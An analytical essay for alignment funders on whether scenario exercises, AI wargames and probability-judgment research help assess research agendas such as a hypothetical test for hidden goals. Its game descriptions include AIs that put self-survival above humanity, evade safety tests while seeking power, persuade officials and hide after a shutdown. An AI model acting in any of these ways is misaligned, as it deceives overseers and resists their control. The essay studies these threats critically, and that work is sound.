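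The main weakness is the small number of conflicts. The 2002 role-playing figure comes from 158 predictions by 933 participants, but they covered only six conflicts, so a method that happens to suit four of them will look excellent no matter how many students take part. In commentaries published with the paper, critics also questioned whether it was a fair test of game theory. Green chose the conflicts and wrote the descriptions and lists of outcomes, and much of the later evidence comes from Green and Armstrong, who promoted the method. The case would be much stronger if independent teams got similar results using conflicts they chose themselves.

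These conflicts also differ greatly from most AI exercises. A student can make a fair attempt at playing a nurse in a pay dispute or an artist in a museum, but nobody has experience of being an AI more capable than any human. Nor can negotiation between players reveal whether a test detects hidden goals. Green's results therefore give some support to role-playing the third and fourth steps of the hidden-goal theory, in which managers decide whether to run the test and whether to hold back a model that fails it, but none to using a game for the second step, which is about whether the test works.

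### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, players lead governments and companies developing increasingly capable AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an early paper about the game, lists several purposes for such role-plays, including education, finding critical decisions and promoting shared visions of beneficial AI, none of which requires the game to predict anything.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three. The players knew more about AI than the public does. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 games, more than half were training for such work.

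The facilitators concluded from these games that races to develop AI are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Both conclusions may be true, but the facilitators also decided on the spot what players' moves led to. A facilitator who thinks racing is dangerous may rule that a race has led to an accident, and later count that accident as part of a pattern in the games. The facilitators' agreement doesn't rule out this bias, because they may have shared the same view of AI from the start.

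The end of the game has a similar problem. A dice roll helps decide whether the most advanced AI turns out to be safe, so the designers have to choose the odds and how much safety research improves them. Players who see safety research improve their odds have learned what the designers believe about safety research. This can be a good way to teach an argument, but a funder shouldn't count the result as new evidence for it.

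The players' choices are more informative. If teams of AI professionals keep neglecting safety research when a rival is close behind, even though they know the rules reward that research, that is some evidence of how real companies might behave. This evidence is weaker than it looks because five of the games were played among strangers at conferences, and no player risked losing a job or a large sum of money.

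### RAND's exercises for officials

The research organisation RAND has run a series of two-hour exercises in which participants advise the president during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide.

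Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. An attack by China might call for military preparations, while a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China, and they thought it would be very hard to do both. They therefore gave high priority to quickly identifying the attacker. They also looked for measures that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

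The organisers hid the attacker's identity from participants in the first turn, so it isn't surprising that participants wanted to know it. Their finding that the best responses were incompatible is more informative, because the organisers hadn't simply told them so. But the exercise can't show whether any response would have worked, because RAND wrote the second turn in advance, and in it the AI agents spread regardless of what participants recommended in the first.

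The four groups were also quite different from one another:

| Run | Current or former government officials | Analysts from RAND or elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

Only the fourth run is close to a meeting of people who have held the relevant jobs. In the third, nine of the twelve participants were junior analysts. The team also changed the scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible if the aim is to collect ideas, as Smith and colleagues say it is, but it makes the runs harder to compare.

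*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with more senior officials, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing, for cyberattacks. The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves and had to rely on its developer's account. They identified independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks as one priority.

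The scenario had removed any independent means of evaluation, so officials were likely to ask for one. A team working on the hidden-goal test could therefore cite their request only as weak evidence of demand. The officials' discussion of the developer is more useful to a sceptical funder. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting a failure and accepting the political and economic damage of turning on a company the state had publicly supported. A government in that position might pay for a good test and still hesitate to act on the result.

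### When the set-up decides the winner

The AI Futures Project runs an exercise based on AI 2027, its written scenario about the rapid development of superhuman AI. About a dozen people play roles such as the US president, the leading companies and the AI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI who once played the AI, describes 30-minute rounds that each represent a few months. AI abilities improve at the pace in AI 2027, whatever the players do to prepare, so research that takes too long has no chance to help, as in Karnofsky's nearcast.

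The exercise and the written scenario also aren't independent. The summary of AI 2027 that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum lists wargames among the things that informed the scenario. If a later game unfolds much like the scenario, this may only show that the organisers used the same assumptions twice.

At the start, dice help decide what the AI values. Adler's roll gave him an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz played the head of OpenAI in another session, which he describes in *AI #92: Behind the Curve* (2024). That game ended well, and he credits the roll, which had produced an AI with almost ideal values. He thought a misaligned AI was far more likely in such a situation and would have led to disaster.

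In that game, Mowshowitz had also given the company's alignment team what it insisted on. Someone who heard only that the company listened to its alignment team and that humanity survived might conclude that the team's work was the reason. He gave alignment no more attention than that because he didn't think the person he was playing would have. When his side tried to raise concerns with the president, the player in that role was busy with geopolitics. Both choices are plausible, but each depended on how a player imagined a public figure.

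Changing which government is careful can reverse the result. In one version of the exercise, the US government is much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers expect it to be, and it leads an international agreement to pause development. The humans won easily when a group played this version. The AIs won easily in another version, where China is the careful and competent government and everyone else behaves roughly as expected.

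A participant in both games attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and international influence, and China was willing to accept almost any deal because it expected to lose the race otherwise. When China proposed a pause instead, it had little to offer an American government and a leading company that weren't worried about losing control. That game also began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

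A funder could therefore find the same slow alignment project useful in the version with a long pause and useless in the other. But each version was played only once in this comparison, and the AI's goals are drawn again for every game, so some of the difference may be luck. One of the organisers also thought China could have played more boldly.

The second game included something close to the hidden-goal test. The American companies' safety tests missed the AI's misalignment because they mainly checked for outrageous actions, and this AI sought power while respecting some ethical limits. This is a useful warning to anyone designing such a test, but it doesn't show how often real tests would fail, because an AI with cruder goals might have been caught.

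Assumptions about how persuasive AIs are can also decide a game. In the same session, the AIs gained influence early by advising every important player, but the participant who described it wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. Mowshowitz also noticed that much depended on when abilities such as superhuman persuasion appeared. If a game master delayed that ability by two rounds, the humans could have time to discover the problem.

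Sometimes the players decide who won only after play has finished. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington, based on AI 2027, in which the players responded to a conspicuous warning by shutting down AI systems around the world. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. In the discussion afterwards, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, so they had lost. They did not play out the years in which this would have happened. A group that thought a hidden AI would struggle without data centres could have declared a human victory from the same final position.

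Another difficulty is that a person plays the AI. Adler, who played it, points out that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. A game master can compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed more often, but nobody knows how much to compensate, and a wrong guess can make weak safety measures look adequate or every measure look hopeless.

Players can still think of possibilities the organisers hadn't written down. In one AI Futures exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, and they mostly refused to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't expect to be able to control the resulting superintelligence. A researcher can examine that idea on its merits, even if the rest of the game was unrealistic. Organisers can also rewrite an exercise to explore other concerns. Sentient Futures' *AGIxAnimals Wargame* started as the AI 2027 exercise, which the group ran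 once unchanged before writing a new scenario about animal welfare. Being easy to rewrite makes these exercises useful for exploring ideas, but it also makes it easy for an organisation to build a game in which its own cause turns out to matter.

### Do players make different decisions afterwards?

The organisers of these AI exercises do not appear to have published any measurement of whether players later made different decisions. The claims about Intelligence Rising's effects on players are the facilitators' impressions, and a survey study they promised does not seem to have appeared. At RAND's exercises, notetakers record what participants say, and facilitators ask them at the end to reconsider their first responses. This can show that someone changed their mind within two hours, but partly because the scenario had just given them new facts.

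Some players have written that they found the games valuable. Adler and Mowshowitz both took lessons from theirs, and Mowshowitz highly recommends playing. But people who already care about AI risk are more likely to accept an invitation, and those who found the day pointless are less likely to write about it. An organiser with more volunteers than places could choose the players by lot, then compare what the players and the remaining volunteers had funded or worked on a year later.

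## Why do detailed scenarios seem more likely than they are?

Adding a detail to a scenario can't make it more likely, because the detail is one more thing that could be wrong. The hidden-goal test is at least as likely to catch a dangerous model as it is to catch one a week before a product launch, after an employee has warned the board. But the longer version may be easier to believe, because it explains why the company was looking. Psychologists have measured several errors of this kind, mostly with questions about medicine, politics and everyday life. Nobody seems to have repeated their experiments with alignment agendas, so we can only guess how large the errors are there.

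### Why a longer story can look more probable

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken former philosophy student called Linda, who cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, and the students apparently judged how well each answer fitted her.

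Knowing the subject didn't prevent the error. When Tversky and Kahneman gave doctors short case histories, an average of 91% ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone. Training in statistics helped more. On one version of the Linda question, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error, compared with 82% of undergraduates.

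Tversky and Kahneman also tested scenarios directly. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability of an outcome alone, and another estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a plausible cause. Students answered a similar question about a flood.

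| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two powers suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |

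The forecasters rated the invasion and the break together as more than three times as likely as the break alone. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applies this result to predictions about technology and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. He also points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the statement about the break to mean a break without an invasion.

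But using separate groups allows another explanation. Perhaps the forecasters who saw only the break in relations hadn't thought of an invasion, and the others gave a higher estimate because the question reminded them of a real danger. In that case the first group's estimate was too low, and the scenario made the second group's more accurate. The two countries didn't suspend relations in 1983, but we can't judge from that one outcome whether 0.14% or 0.47% was the better estimate. The Linda question doesn't have this ambiguity, because each student saw both statements.

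A motive is an especially persuasive detail. In another of the 1983 experiments, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, the figure was 50%. A theory of impact contains many such causes and motives. For example, a research group might add that a new liability law makes companies afraid to release a model that has failed the hidden-goal test. A company's decision to hold the model back then seems much more believable, but the story now also depends on the law.

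Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to produce the error, so 85% is not an estimate of how often people make it in ordinary life. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, has some sympathy for this programme but much less for the attempt to discredit the original findings. The 1983 experiments partly support Gigerenzer. When students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Among students asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% did. An assessor could likewise ask in how many of 100 futures a company would hold back the model. That may not help as much, because futures are harder to picture as a countable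 group than men in a health survey.

### Why a list of routes is persuasive

A research group can also make its agenda look promising by listing several ways it might help. Here each new item is an alternative, so a longer list doesn't make success less likely. The problem is that the list can raise a reader's estimate even when it contains nothing new. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, when the alternative is A, is:

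P(H rather than A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s is the support for a description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Splitting a description into specific cases usually increases its support, because the cases remind people of possibilities they had forgotten or make familiar ones more prominent. The resulting rise in judged probability is called the unpacking effect.

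Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the hidden-goal test prevents a catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "it doesn't" has a support of 8. The judged probability of success is 2/10, or 20%. The research group then lists three ways the test could prevent a catastrophe: a company catches a dangerous model before release, a government auditor catches one afterwards, or other researchers use the test to develop better training. If this raises the support for success to 3.5, the judged probability becomes 3.5/11.5, or about 30%. A critic then lists ways the test could fail to matter, such as a model fooling it, a company ignoring it or a rival group building it first. If this raises the support for failure to 12, the judged probability falls to 3.5/15.5, or about 23%. Both changes come from listing more possibilities, without any new evidence about AI.

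Doctors' judgments show how large the effect can be. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians and asked each for the probability of one outcome, chosen at random:

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
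| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so their probabilities should total 100%. Each physician judged only one outcome, so none was individually inconsistent, but as a group they gave too much weight to whichever outcome they were asked about. The same thing could happen if a funder asked four experts to each assess a different AI scenario. The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. One group of medical students gave the patient a 78% chance of surviving the hospital stay, and another gave a 21% chance of dying during it.

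Listing possible causes can change decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four other conditions, 32% did, although the symptoms and history were identical.

Longer lists don't always have this effect. Sloman and colleagues found that people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", apparently because they thought of the listed examples instead of more typical causes. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai) found in four experiments with 1,115 people that varied examples produced higher estimates than similar ones. *Unpacking Unpacking*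 (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when the details already came easily to mind. Redden and Frederick attribute this to the difficulty of taking in a longer description.

A collection like Nanda's 19 arguments for interpretability could raise or lower a reader's estimate, depending on how strong and varied the arguments are. Three quite different arguments might well persuade more readers than 19 similar ones. Whether the arguments share a step matters a great deal to the real probability, but the reader's estimate may change for unrelated reasons.

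### What happens when people imagine success

People may raise their estimate of an event's likelihood without reading any new details. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did, according to results published in 1978. A second experiment, about a university football team's coming season, had a result in the same direction.

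Derek Koehler reviewed such experiments in 1991 and argued that people become more confident in a claim after any task that has them treat it as true for a while. They see the problem in terms of that claim, interpret the evidence to fit it, and spend less effort looking for alternatives. Explaining how the opposite could happen tends to weaken the effect.

Most methods for judging alignment research involve a task of this kind. In a nearcast, the assessor supposes that Magma is a year away from transformative AI, and in a safety case sketch, the writers suppose that the research has succeeded. Buhl and colleagues' sketch may do less harm than most because its purpose was to find the gaps. A researcher who has spent three years on the hidden-goal test has presumably imagined it working many times, but Carroll's experiments don't show whether years of imagining success have a stronger effect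 than a few minutes.

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Imagining it made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, and less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. If the same is true of research, scenarios would favour agendas whose success is easy to picture, such as a test that sets off an alarm and stops a launch, over agendas whose success is harder to picture, such as a theorem about how networks generalise.

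### Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years collecting forecasts from political experts. He sorted the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. The foxes were usually better forecasters. Tetlock also had experts work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Consultants sell such exercises as a cure for overconfidence, so one might expect them to make hedgehogs think more like foxes.

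According to Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the Canadian exercise, but the totals averaged 158% afterwards. The experts had worked through increasingly specific stories, such as one in which Quebec left Canada and Alberta then considered its ties with the United States. They raised the probability of each story without lowering the others enough. The effect was largest among foxes who specialised in the subject.

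In his review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's 2005 book reporting the exercises, Steve LeCompte adds that the effect was greater for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. When the experts learned of their logical errors, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise. Both findings are relevant to assessing an alignment agenda, because nearly all AI scenarios are about change and a funder would probably look for open-minded specialists to do the assessment.

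It is less certain that the scenarios made the forecasts less accurate. Caplan stresses that the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, while LeCompte describes the evidence of lower accuracy as limited. LeCompte's more cautious reading seems right, because two countries provide few independent tests. A higher probability for secession may also have been quite reasonable, since Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about 50.6% to 49.4%. The total of 158% was still an error, because the combined probability of the possible outcomes can't exceed 100%.

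How much this error harms a funding decision depends on which scenarios the assessor overestimates. In the earlier made-up figures, the hidden-goal test added 2.6 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. If an assessor inflated the probabilities of all three scenarios by 58%, the test would seem to add 4.1 points. The estimated benefits of every other agenda would rise by the same proportion, so their ranking wouldn't change, but the funder might spend too much on alignment as a whole.

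Uneven inflation is worse. Suppose the assessor develops only the moderately hard scenario in detail, and its probability rises from 30% to 50%. The three probabilities now add up to 120%, so the assessor scales them back to about 42%, 42% and 17%. Even then, the test seems to add 3.8 points, almost 50% more than before. Some participants in a later forecasting tournament received training in building scenarios. The training, which Collins describes in *Better forecasting*, included the rule that the probabilities of all options must add up to 100%. A forecaster can use that rule to spot an impossible total, but not to work out which scenario gained too much.

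In 2001 Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow published a similar experiment about the past. They asked specialists how likely the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been to end peacefully, and how likely to end in violence. Specialists who first divided the violent endings into more specific ones, such as fighting that stayed in the Caribbean or a nuclear war, judged violence more likely. LeCompte reports that imagining alternative histories again pushed the totals well above 100%, especially among foxes. There is no way to check which specialists were closer to the truth. But scenario exercises about the past did help experts remember their own old forecasts more accurately. That could help a funder who is reviewing a five-year-old grant and feels that the result was obvious all along.

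### Plans made from the inside

Kahneman once led a team that was writing a school course on judgment and decision-making. The members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Then one of them, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took another eight years.

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used this story in 1993 to distinguish two ways of predicting. People who take the inside view imagine how the plan in front of them will unfold, while those who take the outside view look at how similar projects turned out. The expert had known the figures for the other teams but hadn't used them until someone asked. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that even a project's most likely course is usually unlikely, because so many different things can delay the project.

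In 1994, Roger Buehler and colleagues compared how long students expected to take to finish their final theses with how long they actually took. On average, the students expected to need 34 days and took 56. When asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they estimated 49 days on average, which was still too short. A scenario labelled "pessimistic" can therefore still be too optimistic.

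A team takes the inside view when it expects to finish the hidden-goal test in two years because it can picture each stage of the work. A funder could instead ask how long earlier auditing tools took and how many AI companies used them. Looking at past cases is most useful for the early steps of a theory of impact, where comparable cases exist. But people can disagree about which cases are comparable. The team might compare its test to security software, which companies buy readily, while a critic might compare it to medical screening tests, which can take years of trials.

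### Who picks the scenario?

The people who know an agenda best usually write the case for it, and they can choose the future in which it matters most. Here are three agendas in the same made-up scenarios as before. The figures are the percentage points each would add to the chance of a good outcome:

| How hard alignment is | Hidden-goal test | Worst-case theory | Better training on human feedback |
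|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50%) | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Moderately hard (30%) | +10 | 0 | +3 |
| Very hard (20%) | −2 | +12 | +3 |
| In the supporters' chosen scenario | +10 | +12 | +3 |
| Across all scenarios | +2.6 | +2.4 | +3.0 |

If each team writes only about its best scenario, worst-case theory looks four times as valuable as better training, but better training comes first across all three scenarios. Checking the numbers in the three applications wouldn't reveal the problem, because they could all be correct.

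This can happen even when the teams are honest. People who expect alignment to be moderately hard have a good reason to work on the hidden-goal test, while those who expect it to be very hard have a good reason to prefer theory. A team's shared belief in the scenario that favours its work may therefore only reflect who chose to join. Team members' salaries also depend on the agenda, which gives them less reason to look for scenarios in which it fails.

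This part of the case against scenarios rests on argument, as no experiment appears to have measured how much an alignment team's choice of scenario favours its own agenda. Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating futures*, warn that other people can distort or hijack a story about the future once it circulates, and that no one group controls how it develops. They based this view on workshops and broad reading across several disciplines, and did not measure how often it happens. The table does show that the choice of scenario can reverse a ranking, and a funder can check for this by asking every team to fill in every row.

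### When neglect is the bigger problem

Defenders of scenarios can reply that people make the opposite error when they have no scenario to think about. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated probabilities for two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the latter an average of 50%. The others were given three more named diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although this covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The doctors with the short list also thought gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was about twice as likely as the others did (31% against 16%).

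Redelmeier and colleagues therefore suggest breaking up the alternatives to a favoured hypothesis to reduce overconfidence, and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. In an experiment with 32 men who had planned searches for missing people, those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area thought it more likely that the person was outside it than those who had considered scenarios inside it. A planner who never considers how the person could have left might keep searching the wrong area, but considering only those scenarios might lead a planner to abandon the right one.

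Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. This distinction is sensible, although a funder who starts by asking what could happen will usually have to decide how likely it is before spending money.

When people are still deciding which outcomes to consider, overlooking an outcome is a greater danger than overestimating its likelihood. Many of Shell's managers in 1972 expected oil to stay plentiful, and making a shortage seem somewhat too likely would probably have done them less harm than ignoring it. A ministry with no plan for an AI system that its developer can't shut down is in a similar position, especially if the first preparations are cheap.

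Overestimating a scenario's probability is the greater danger when people already know the scenarios and have to divide a fixed budget. Staff at an alignment funder may have read dozens of stories about models with hidden goals, so another one is unlikely to bring up a possibility they had overlooked. It can still make that future more vivid than one in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI systems that hide nothing. Any extra money for the hidden-goal test then comes out of work on gradual handover, which nobody has described as well.

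## Do scenario exercises improve decisions or only raise confidence?

A scenario can distort people's probabilities and still improve their decisions, for instance by prompting a funder to pay for a cheap precaution that nobody had thought of. To find out which effect matters more, researchers have to compare people who used scenarios with similar people who didn't. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgment, all with students as participants. An older European Environment Agency review of 52 pieces of research found little compelling evidence for the large claims people often make about scenarios.

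### Do people become more or less confident?

Planners often recommend scenarios as a remedy for overconfidence because they expect people who have imagined several futures to be less sure of any single forecast. Two early experiments tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students forecast business issues they had chosen themselves, such as a company's profit margin or market share. Each student gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. After working with scenarios, the students gave wider ranges. Schoemaker attributes this to one bias counteracting another. People find detailed stories more believable than they should, so a story about an unlikely outcome can make them take it seriously when they would otherwise have ignored it.

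Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 psychology students one scenario, two scenarios or none. The students then forecast things like Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over the next 50 years. Those who had read any scenario were more confident than those who had read none, and reading two conflicting scenarios didn't make them less confident than reading one.

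Phadnis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the discrepancy. Schoemaker had no control group, unlike Kuhn and Sniezek. Students asked for the same range twice may widen it simply because they take the second request as a sign that their first answer was wrong. The MBA students also knew more about their subject. Someone with no idea how many murders there will be in Chicago in 50 years may feel much better informed after reading a page about it.

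Both results could also be right, because confidence in a forecast isn't the same as the range of values someone thinks possible. Kuhn and Sniezek measured the two separately, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect how uncertain the students were about the values. Suppose an assessor expects four leading AI companies to be using the hidden-goal test by 2030, with a 90% range of two to five. After reading two scenarios, the assessor still expects four but widens the range to between one and eight. The assessor also feels surer of the forecast, because they have now studied the question properly. Their confidence has then fallen on Schoemaker's measure, which is based on the width of the range, but risen on a rating scale.

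Phadnis and colleagues worked with people closer to real decisions. Their participants were transport executives, freight company owners, government planners and other experts, whom US public agencies had invited to help assess investments in roads, railways and ports. At one port, the experts judged 15 possible investments for the next 30 years. They said whether the port should make each one and how confident they were, on a scale from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (certain). Their average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after they had seen several scenarios.

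Yet about 70% of the individual judgments had changed, either in the recommendation or in the confidence behind it. At a state transport department, 55% changed, while the share of judgments that experts held with the highest confidence stayed at 46%. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, apparently summarizes the same research and reports that participants' confidence "never wavered". Average confidence did stay the same, but only because individual increases and decreases cancelled out.

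Even a perfect measurement of confidence can't show whether the workshops helped, because nobody will know for decades how many of the recommendations were right. If the scenarios improved the recommendations without changing the experts' average confidence, their calibration still changed.

### How one scenario changes a verdict

The experts in the port workshop answered the same questions three times, so Phadnis and colleagues could see how a single scenario affected their opinions. After the first round, the team randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping a similar mix of employers in each group. Each group watched a video about its scenario and discussed what the region would need in that future. Every expert then divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed one to three that would be wasteful. The experts answered the questions again, heard from the groups that had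 worked on other scenarios, and answered a third time.

After the single scenario, 288 of 404 judgments had changed:

| How the group rated the investment in its scenario | Changed judgments | Changes in the investment's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 63% |
| Neither useful nor wasteful | 156 | 48% |
| Wasteful | 70 | 31% |

After spending a morning on one imagined future, the experts tended to favour what would work in it. The scenarios were assigned at random, so getting one was no evidence that it was likely. The experts were also asked what the port should do over the next 30 years, not what it should do if their scenario came true.

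The discussion may account for part of the effect. If an expert's colleagues all argued for a new rail line, the group would probably rate the line as useful, and the expert would probably recommend it afterwards, whatever the scenario. Experts who had been certain of a judgment changed it 37% of the time, compared with 71% for all judgments, but part of that gap exists because someone already certain that the port should build something can't become more favourable.

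Seeing several scenarios, by contrast, moved experts toward more flexible options. At a federal transport agency, 27 experts recommended how the government should invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors, before and after a scenario workshop. The least flexible of the four options was to carry out specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure and decide later. After the workshop, the share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

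None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice for their planning, so we can't tell how many experts would have changed their minds after a day of ordinary discussion. The questionnaire also pointed out which options were more flexible, and people who have spent a day hearing that the future is uncertain may guess which answer the organisers would like. The result is plausible, but 15 percentage points is probably too precise an estimate of the scenarios' own effect.

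In alignment funding, the flexible option might be to fund the hidden-goal team for six months and decide about the rest of the money after the first results. That isn't always wise, since a team with six months of funding may struggle to hire anyone good.

### Are the new decisions better?

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested how scenario planning affected the decisions of 252 graduate management students. It reduced framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. It also improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did, but according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions. The framing result is stronger because researchers can observe framing bias in the choices people make.

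In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) studied the choices people made. Participants used software to explore a large set of options for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future, and then recommended a strategy. The software presented the future to some participants as scenarios and to others as forecasts. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose a robust strategy, meaning one that did well across the full range of uncertainty. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

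Whether a robust option is the better choice depends on the probabilities. In the earlier made-up figures, better training on human feedback added three percentage points to the chance of a good outcome however hard alignment was, while the hidden-goal test added ten if alignment was moderately hard and subtracted two if it was very hard. Training on human feedback is the robust option, and it is also the best one under the original probabilities. But if the chance that alignment is moderately hard were 50% instead of 30%, with a 30% chance that it is easy and a 20% chance that it is very hard, the hidden-goal test would add 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 4.6 points. A funder who focused on the worst case would then give up 1.6 points to protect against it. That may be a sensible trade if the worst case is extinction, but Gong and colleagues' result doesn't show how much that protection is worth.

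A smaller experiment produced weaker results. In *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023) had 11 employees of a manufacturer and 36 engineering students choose between two product designs, using reports on cost and environmental impact. In a second round, the reports for some participants also described two future scenarios. These participants' ratings of their own decision-making changed more favourably than the control group's on six of seven measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On three of the six, the scenario group's ratings had not improved, and the control group's had got worse. Parolin and colleagues treat the results as initial evidence that scenarios help, a more favourable reading than the results support.

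*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) found much larger changes, but in how people described their habits. It surveyed 170 employees of American organisations before and after a series of scenario workshops. On a five-point scale, their average score for a rational style fell from 3.78 to 2.71, and their average score for an intuitive style rose from 2.91 to 4.02. Both scores hardly changed in a comparison group of 44 people who attended no workshops. Workshop participants also reported depending more on advice and being less inclined to put decisions off or make them on impulse.

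Bodin and colleagues welcome the move towards intuition as a sign of more creative thinking. But the items on the rational scale include double-checking one's sources and thinking carefully about decisions, and a funder would hardly want its staff to do less of either. A few workshops are also unlikely to have changed such habits by more than a point on a five-point scale. Participants may just have learned which style the facilitators valued. The comparison group was not random, because its members had volunteered, and it began with a rational score of only 2.97. The paper itself lists the lack of a control group among its limitations. Chermack, one of the researchers, had also developed the method used in the workshops.

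### When scenarios made forecasts worse

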